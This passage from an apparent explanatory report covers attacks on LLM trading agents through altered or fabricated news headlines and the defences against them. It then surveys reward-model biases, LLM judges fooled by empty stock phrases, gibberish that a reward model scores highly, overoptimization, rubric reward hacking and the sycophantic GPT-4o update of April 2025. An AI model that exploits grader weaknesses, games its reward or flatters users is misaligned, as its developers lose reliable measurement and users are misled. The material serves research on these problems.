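Rizvani and colleagues studied a different problem, in which the program misreads the text. They altered headlines in ways that people cannot see but that change the text a program receives. One alteration made their system fail to link 99% of headlines to the right company, an error about topic. The other reversed the tone that FinBERT, a language model for financial text, assigned to about 66% of headlines. Cleaning the text first, so that the program receives only what a person would see, should prevent both errors.

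To measure the financial cost of these errors, they simulated trading in ten large US stocks over 14 months. With unaltered headlines, the system returned 19.2%. They then altered the headlines about one stock on one day and reran the whole period, repeating this for each stock and each day with news about it. The two types of alteration reduced the final return by 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 17.7 points at worst.

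This is a surprisingly large effect for one day's headlines. Each day's score counts toward the seven-day average, and one changed trade alters how much money is available for later trades, so a small early difference can grow. With the first alteration, the worst loss came from changing Tesla headlines on February 28, 2024, and the best result, a gain of 4.6 points, came from changing Nvidia headlines the next day. Both dates are near the start of the test. Changing a few decisions at random would show how much of the average loss came from the misreadings and how much came from disturbing a strategy that happened to do well.

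In AutoRedTrader, an experiment that Ren and colleagues summarise, 69% of fabricated news items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. Because this agent traded on Bitcoin data and was given different fabricated items, the lower figure doesn't show that it was safer than Wang and Saxena's agent.

### When many agents read the same feed

Trading on any report that looks credible meets the first part of the definition of an alignment hazard, because the agent's owner wants it to trade only on true ones. The harm from one agent can be trivial. Wang and Saxena found that a single false report changed the result of a simulated $10,000 account by an average of $30 or $125, depending on the report's direction, and both changes happened to be gains. The harm could be much greater if thousands of agents made the same trade at once.

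Some evidence suggests that they would. The three newer models come from different developers, yet all usually sold everything when shown the SEC headline. Without a headline, they responded much less alike to price movements. Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after large falls, and Gemini often bought. Wang and Saxena's companion paper also cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If all their errors were equally correlated, the standard formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) gives a correlation *ρ* of about 0.7. In another study the paper cites, AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and the more capable models acted more alike.

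To estimate the effect on prices, Wang and Saxena simulated a stock worth $100. Each agent holds 300 shares, makes a decision every four minutes, and sells as often as the real models did in the tests. Other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price falls below $100. Steady selling of 200 shares a second should therefore lower the price by about $2.50, and in the simulation, selling 120,000 shares at that rate lowered it by 2.6%.

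Four hundred agents together held the same 120,000 shares. After a false headline, they sold most of them within four minutes, at up to about 470 shares a second. These sales should have lowered the price by nearly $6. The price actually fell by an average of 9.6%, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and trading became harder as the price swung. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. That share rose to 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 300.

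These thresholds depend heavily on the agents acting at the same time. When each agent ran on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused such a fall in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%. Mixing the three models barely helped. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents, or 1% of the accounts Robinhood reported. But those accounts presumably hold many different stocks, and their owners choose different models and news sources. The simulation can show how a crash might happen, but estimating its likelihood would require data on how many accounts would react to the same headline.

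### Source checks, position limits and layered review

Wang and Saxena tested layered review on eight stocks. In the most successful design, three model calls assess the stock separately, a fourth combines their views, and a fifth decides on the trade. False news items changed 9% of this design's decisions, compared with 75% for a single call. The rate was 28% for a simple chain of news analyst, risk reviewer and trader. It was 74% when three analysts debated, apparently because they settled on the false story together and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation.

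The false claim still appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run. The traders that resisted it did so because the summary they received was more hedged, which might reflect better judgment or just more caution. Caution alone helped the single-call agent in another test, where false items changed 28% of its decisions in a conservative trading mode, 55% in a medium mode and 70% in an aggressive one. On ordinary news, the best layered design traded as often as the single agent, but only one stock in eight produced any trades. A fairer test would include genuine reports of sudden trouble, because an agent that ignores every startling report will resist hoaxes but will also keep its shares when a chief executive really has resigned over fraud.

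Checking the source addresses the fault more directly. In the companion paper's simulation, agents that waited for a second source did not react to the false headline, but only because the simulation included no second source. In real markets, other outlets often repeat a false report, as CNBC and then Reuters did with the tariff headline of 2025. When the check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the simulated market crashed in at least 80% of runs. Checking only the source's label would help less, because the replayed hoaxes came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a wire service's press release, and would probably all have passed.

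A digital signature on a company filing is harder to fake, but it proves only who issued the statement, not that it is true. Many true reports also have no signature when they first appear. Wang and Saxena found that none of 15 published designs for trading agents both recorded where its news came from and looked for a second source.

Position limits work even when no one knows whether the news is true. In the tests, one false item typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. A rule limiting purchases on unconfirmed news to 10% of buying power would have held this to $2,000. When the news is true, the agent would lose seven-eighths of its early profit under this rule, unless it could confirm the report in time to buy the rest.

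How the loss limit works matters as much as its size. In the simulation with 400 agents, stopping any agent from trading once it had lost 3% reduced the average fall after the headline from 9.6% to 3.6%. When the rule instead sold the agent's shares at that point, each round of sales pushed more agents past their limit, and the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

Freezing new orders for ten minutes after a sudden drop worked best, limiting the average fall to 1.1%. The pause that US exchanges use did not start once in 300 runs with the headline, because the agents sold slowly enough that the five-minute average used to trigger it fell too. A drawback of the freeze is that the agents' own trades can set it off on quiet days. This happened 2.4 times an hour with 400 Gemini agents.

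Any such limit must be enforced outside the language model, because a limit written into the prompt is only more text in the model's input, and the news could outweigh it. Wang and Saxena examined the seven designs with released code and found no stop-loss or position limit enforced outside the model. US brokers with market access must already block orders above preset credit or capital limits, but those limits may be far higher than what a customer would want to risk on one social media post.

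None of these measures helps much with a false report that the agent has already stored. Some agents keep a memory from one day to the next, so they can go on trading on a report after its publisher has withdrawn it. Ren and colleagues warn that an agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it traded, because its stated reasons can differ from what produced the order. Rerunning the decision with and without the suspect report is a better test, but it requires a record of everything the agent saw, the contents of its memory, and the model version. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision.

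## How reward models come to score surface features

Developers use a reward model to score another model's answers during training because human judgments are slow and expensive, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. They collect a limited number of human judgments and train the reward model to predict what people would choose in other cases.

### From paired answers to a score

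Reward models are trained on comparisons. A rater reads a question and two answers, then chooses the better answer. Developers typically collect tens of thousands of these choices.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last step changed, so that it produces a single number instead of predicting the next word. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes this step as:

*r* = *w* · *h* + *b*

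Here *h* is a long list of numbers that represents the question and answer inside the model, *w* is a list of learned weights, and *b* is a constant.

To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 in A's favor predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions.

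Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which for each comparison is:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the model gave a 95% probability to the answer the rater chose, the loss is 0.05. If it gave that answer 5%, the loss is 3.0. The rater's reasons for choosing the answer don't affect the loss.

Suppose every pair contains a longer and a shorter answer, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, and the answers differ in no other way. If the model gives the longer answer a probability *P*, its average loss is −0.6 log *P* − 0.4 log(1 − *P*). This loss is smallest when *P* is 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

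That gap describes the raters accurately, but using the scores can exaggerate their preference for length. Anyone who picks the higher-scoring answer will pick the longer one every time, although raters did so only 60% of the time. The model may also extend the pattern to answers unlike any that raters saw. If the longer answers in the data had about 100 extra words, and the score rises steadily with length, an answer with 500 extra words would score about 2 points higher, which predicts that raters would choose it 88% of the time, though they might find it tiresome.

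### Three sources of bias

A reward model can favour long answers because raters do prefer them, in which case it has learned their preference correctly. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developers wanted, since people don't always choose the answer that serves them best.

Length can also be correlated with something that raters like. Suppose raters care only about correctness and choose the correct answer 90% of the time, and that the longer answer is the correct one in 70% of pairs. They will still choose the longer answer in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of pairs. A reward model that can tell which answer is correct gains nothing from using length, but one that can't will learn to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. This is a case of shortcut learning, and it should be worst on questions that are too hard for the reward model to judge.

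Finally, the model can exaggerate, giving a feature more weight than the raters' choices support.

The remedy depends on why the reward model favors long answers. If raters like padding, developers need different instructions or different raters, because more data of the same kind will only reinforce the preference. If longer answers in the data just happen to be correct more often, developers need examples of short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Researchers can tell which problem they have by changing only one feature of an answer and comparing how people and the model react.

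### Length in the reward models of 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how closely reward models' scores tracked answer length. They built the reward models on Llama-7B, a small language model of the time, and trained them on three sets of comparisons. They had a language model write eight answers to each question, then calculated the correlation between length and score within each group.

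| Dataset | Where the choices came from | Longer answer chosen | Reward model matches the choice | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical questions | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores were strongly correlated with length. The model predicted the raters' choices less than six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer would have. This fits the idea that a model relies on length when it can't detect quality, although the other two datasets don't follow the same order.

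Singhal and colleagues also tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, even in pairs where the raters had chosen the shorter one. The model may therefore have learned most of what it did from a fairly small number of easy pairs.

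These models are now old, and developers have since tried to remove the bias. But the experiment shows how a slight preference in the data can become a strong pattern in the scores.

### How far models depart from people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of it. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can change other things by accident, so they had GPT-4o rewrite that version without the feature and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

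They then scored the pairs with four reward models and asked three general language models to choose between the answers. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for coin flips. Some of this disagreement must come from noise in the human judgments, since a majority vote of three people is an imprecise measure of what people in general prefer.

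The way the scores work may also explain some of this. If people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the reward model learns exactly that rate, it could still score the longer answer higher in every pair. It would then disagree with people on 40% of pairs without having exaggerated their preference for length.

That explanation fails for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs. Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature showed a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36).

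Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data and found that when only one answer used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. People in the new experiment also liked lists, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. The models' preference for lists therefore seems to reflect a preference that raters really have.

Raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data, but people liked jargon less when it was the only difference between the answers. Technical terms probably tended to appear in answers that were better for other reasons, and the models learned to reward the terms themselves. Alternatively, the researchers suggest that people may notice jargon more when nothing else distinguishes the answers.

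Reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. General language models chose them about 75–85% of the time, which is a problem for developers who use these models as a cheap substitute for human raters.

### Language models as graders

Instead of training a reward model, developers can ask a language model to judge an answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the resulting score is an approximation of an approximation. It reflects what one model has learned about human preferences, along with that model's blind spots.

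Grading should be easier when the grader has a reference answer and only has to say whether the response matches it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a serious weakness in this kind of grading too. They noticed it when a model they were training began to answer questions with only a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, and the grader, a large open model called Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these responses correct.

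They then tested ten responses with no content, each either a stock opening phrase or a bare symbol, on five sets of mostly mathematical and general reasoning questions. The table shows how often some of the graders accepted these responses, and how well each grader agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted |
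|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a grader | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| The same, with extra empty examples | 0.90 | 0.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty responses more than four times as often. The ordinary test missed this because it used only genuine attempts at the questions. Newer models have replaced all of these graders, so little can be inferred from these rates about current ones. Still, high agreement on ordinary answers would be weak evidence of safety for any grader.

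Larger models were not consistently better. Within the Qwen family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had good agreement and few false acceptances, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five votes reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Removing the question from the grader's input helped a great deal in mathematics. On one set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. When given the question, the large model may solve the problem itself, find that its solution matches the reference, and answer yes without properly checking the response. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and graders often need the question to judge whether two differently worded answers agree.

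The last two rows of the table show how training helped. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 generated solutions, marked it as a wrong answer, and added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones. None of the added sentences matched the phrases in the test. The resulting grader accepted almost no empty answers and still agreed well with people. But ordinary grader training had already cut the rate of accepting empty answers from 12.6% to 1.1%, so the extra examples account for only the remaining improvement. They helped more in the worst single case, reducing the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

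### Gibberish that scores well

A long or flattering answer at least looks like something a person might prefer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model could also give high scores to text that any reader would recognise as meaningless. They trained a language model to search for such text, using only the scores as feedback. Their main target was a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well these models pick the better answer.

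Reference answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average. The gibberish found by two versions of the search scored 33.6 and 43.8, and in the more successful version all 800 outputs beat the GPT-5 answer to the same question. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 26.3-point gap between that version's average and GPT-5's means odds of about 260 billion to one that a rater would choose the gibberish.

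Raters compared ordinary answers, so they did not teach the model this preference, and their choices provide almost no information about how to score strings that no one would write. The model still scores those strings. Sequences of random tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, scored −3.4 on average, so the model doesn't reward everything unfamiliar. High scores go to unusual patterns that a thorough search can find.

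The search was also less constrained than ordinary training. The researchers designed it to produce output outside normal language and switched off the penalty that usually keeps a model close to where it started. Their result shows that the errors exist but not how often ordinary training would reach them.

### Newer models that penalize length

Some recent reward models have the opposite length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become much longer and remain correct. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a wordy correct one of about 480.

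An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, was much better at choosing the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models were worse at choosing wordy correct answers, and sometimes scored the short wrong answer higher. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected.

One of these models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27. Both results can be right, because longer answers in an ordinary collection may be better. A simple correlation with length therefore can't show whether a reward model has a length bias.

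The evidence on flattery is also mixed. Nadaf tested two reward models from 2024 on pairs of answers that differed in one feature, and both scored the sycophantic version much lower. One also penalized length, while the other was nearly neutral on it. But the test used only three pairs for length and two each for sycophancy, confidence and formatting. Nadaf reports the score differences relative to how much they vary, and with only two pairs that variation can be tiny by chance, which makes the effect look very large. Nadaf recommends using many more examples and treats these results as indicating only the direction of an effect.

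Another test in the same paper suggests the opposite for one of the models. When Nadaf shifted that model's internal state in the direction associated with agreement or wordiness, its score went up. This test also has problems, because shifts towards confidence and towards hedging both raised the score, even though these are nearly opposites.

Fein and colleagues studied a more harmful kind of sycophancy with far more examples. They took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The four newer models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 58% of cases, compared with 63% for the older one. A reward model can evidently penalize gushing praise and still favour a user's wrong answer.

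All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed doubt. When only the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Changing the training pairs

The most obvious way to correct length bias is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until, for each difference in length, the longer and the shorter answer had won equally often. This removed the correlation between score and length on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than guessing, and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Some of the lost accuracy had come from following length, and some of the loss may reflect the smaller dataset.

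Another change worked better, although it did not target length. The researchers added pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question. A model can rank these pairs correctly only by checking whether each answer fits the question. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on all three datasets, and the correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43.

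For each surface feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original choice as the winner. After further training on these counterfactual pairs, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

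Disagreement between the models and people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so training them to score both lower moved them further from human preferences. A developer who wants less flattery than people choose might still be happy with the result.

### Separating length from quality

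Fein and colleagues repaired finished reward models without retraining them. They recorded a model's internal state *h* for wordy correct answers and for concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction *p* that stands for wordiness, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction before the model calculated its score:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

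After the repair, the older DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been penalizing wordiness, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if the repair removes a penalty. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a more practical test, each model picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems. Its choice was correct 62.1% of the time before the repair and 62.8% after, a small but real gain.

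The same method worked less consistently for expressions of confidence. The researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well the label a model scored highest correlated with whether it got the answer right. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, applying the method at full strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 because the method also removed useful information, but a half-strength version did no harm.

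The method failed to correct the models' tendency to side with the user. Reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. These models' internal signal for agreeing with the user apparently overlaps with signals that help identify a good answer.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, a paper from April 2026, also applies its correction during scoring. It covers five style features, including the number of characters and paragraphs.

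### Bayesian non-negative reward models

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed how the model calculates its score. Their formula is:

*r* = *θ* · *Φ*

Here *θ* is a list of factors describing one answer, and *Φ* is a list of weights that all answers share. Neither can contain negative numbers, and training pushes most entries towards zero. A factor keeps a large weight only if it helps to explain many of the raters' choices. The method is Bayesian because it treats both lists as uncertain, starts from an assumption about their likely values, and then revises that assumption using the data.

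The method is meant to discard quirks of a few answers and keep real signs of quality. But length also helps to explain many choices, and nothing in the formula marks it as irrelevant, so only testing can show whether the method removes it.

Duan and colleagues used a test set in which the wrong answer is deliberately longer and better formatted than the right one. The correlation between score and length was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for theirs, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Their model may have switched to formatting or some other feature of the wrong answers. On an easier set, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.9%.

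Those models were small. When the researchers applied the method to a larger, already strong reward model, its score on a standard test rose from 93.1 to 93.6.

### When a repair moves the bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one feature from a score can shift the bias to another. They trained a small language model against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted a penalty for length:

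new score = original score − *λ* × (number of tokens / 100)

The answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. With *λ* set to zero, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty evidently caused the shift. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model scores direct answers above hedged ones. Once extra words lowered the score, dropping expressions of doubt may have become an easy way to raise it.

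Checking the repaired score on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed this. Developers often use such a set to estimate how much a score depends on length, then subtract that amount, so the repaired score automatically passes a length test on the same answers. But the trained model writes new answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on the fixed set can distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in it.

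A review of 30 published repairs found that none reported enough evidence to show that it worked, though some may have. The review recommends testing a repair by using the repaired score to train at least two different models, or to pick the best of many answers from each, and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the results.

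## What training against a flawed score does to a model

A reward model that slightly overvalues padding or flattery does little harm if developers only read its scores. In training, though, the scores determine which answers a model learns to produce, and the highest-scoring answers tend to be the ones the reward model overvalues most.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to use a score is to have a model write several answers to a question and keep the one that scores highest. Researchers call this best-of-*n* sampling. Suppose the score has two parts:

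score = quality + surface appeal

Surface appeal is anything that raises the score without improving the answer. Suppose also that the two parts of the score are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores here have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best-scoring of 16 answers averages about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Both parts of the score vary equally, so each contributes half of this on average. The chosen answer therefore averages 1.25 on quality, compared with 1.77 if it had been chosen by quality alone.

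The average answer had a surface appeal of zero, so the other 1.25 comes entirely from selection. Choosing from 1,000 answers raises it to about 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of zero is:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(surface appeal))

If surface appeal had a variance of only 0.1, it would make up 9% of the winning score instead of half.

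Reinforcement learning goes further than picking a winner. It changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, then repeats the process with new answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, use a common version called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

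advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can give a tiny bias in the score a large effect on training. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, but eight contain a stock phrase that adds 0.01 to the score. The standard deviation is then 0.005, so answers with the phrase get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. A bonus of 10 points would have the same effect. Real differences in quality normally outweigh such a small bonus, but those differences may shrink as the model gets better at a task.

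### When the errors have heavy tails

In the example with 16 answers, more selection always improves quality, though by less than the score indicates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that more selection can fail to improve quality if the score's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. (Formally, *e*<sup>*tx*</sup> × P(error > *x*) grows without limit for every positive *t*.) The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

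If an answer's quality and surface appeal are both normally distributed, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from 5 points of each as from no quality and 10 points of surface appeal, so the top-scoring answers are good.

If surface appeal is replaced by an error that is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*³, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 answers, while a quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. Most answers that score above 10 are therefore ordinary answers with an unusually large error. Answers scoring above 3 average about 1.3 on quality, those above 10 about 0.3, and those above 100 about 0.03. Kwa and colleagues prove that under such conditions the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of unselected ones as the required score rises.

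Developers often try to contain errors by limiting how far training moves a model from its starting point. They measure this drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(*y*) × ln(P(*y*) / P₀(*y*))

The sum runs over all possible answers *y*. P₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and P(*y*) is the probability after training. If the probabilities haven't changed, the KL is zero. For best-of-*n*, it is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 for 16 answers.

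This limit also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. With the 1/*x*³ errors, suppose a model behaves as before except that one reply in 100,000 has an error above a million. Its average score rises by at least 10, but the KL is only about 0.0003. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the limit keeps improving quality.

They also tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found little to exploit, since using the best string in 1% of replies would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. Zhang and colleagues later found gibberish with far higher scores on a different reward model. But high scores alone don't establish a heavy tail, because the tail also depends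 on how often the starting model would write such text.

Capping a score prevents it from having a heavy tail on the high side, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can cause other problems. For example, if developers cap the profits and losses that count toward a trading agent's reward, the agent has no incentive to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

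Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as training continues. Having people judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which typically rose at first and later fell.

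Two formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *R* is the gain in gold score and *d* is the square root of the KL. The constant *α* reflects how strongly the gold score rises at first, and *β* how strongly it then bends downward. Both depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. (The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope would be infinite.)

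The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

| Method | Slope | Peak | Gain at the peak | Whole gain lost at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *α* − 2*βd* | *d* = *α*/(2*β*) | *α*²/(4*β*) | 2 times the peak's *d* |
| Reinforcement learning | *α* − *β* ln *d* − *β* | ln *d* = *α*/*β* − 1 | *βd* | about 2.7 times the peak's *d* |

For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers.

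Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so the gold score began to fall later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.

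Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as ones so long that extra length no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their own tests suggested light tails when Gao's showed a decline. They say the errors are probably not independent of quality, so whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make the answer worse.

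The gold model stands in for people, so the curves measure the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between people's labels and what people want.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple parabola in *d* fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not be essential. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in the gold score.

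Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they prove that:

gain in quality ≤ *σ* × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the KL limit, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-16, *K* is about 1.8, so with *σ* = 1 and plenty of data the ceiling is about 1.9. Choosing by true quality gains 1.77, just under the ceiling.

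Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't raise the ceiling, because the comparisons carry no more information about which answers are best. The drift limit should therefore grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. In experiments over that range, the peak gold score closely followed the predicted square root of the logarithm, although the plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxy. These experiments again used a gold reward model, and they chose or reweighted answers from a fixed starting model instead of training a new one.

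Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

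One curve probably fell as the other rose because the tricks that earned higher scores from GPT-4o-mini made the answers worse. Harshness alone can't explain the divergence, since a consistently harsh grader would give lower scores throughout. Heavy tails can't explain it either, because a rubric score lies between 0 and 100%. *MetaRubric* (2026) found a similar divergence and reports that graders sometimes gave credit for information that wasn't in the answer at all.

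A stronger grader gives undeserved credit much less often, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

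But the rubrics were also flawed. When the panel judged medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred those from the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged without them, it preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and only about 9% went to being correct or leaving something out.

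### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger, doubts and rash decisions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

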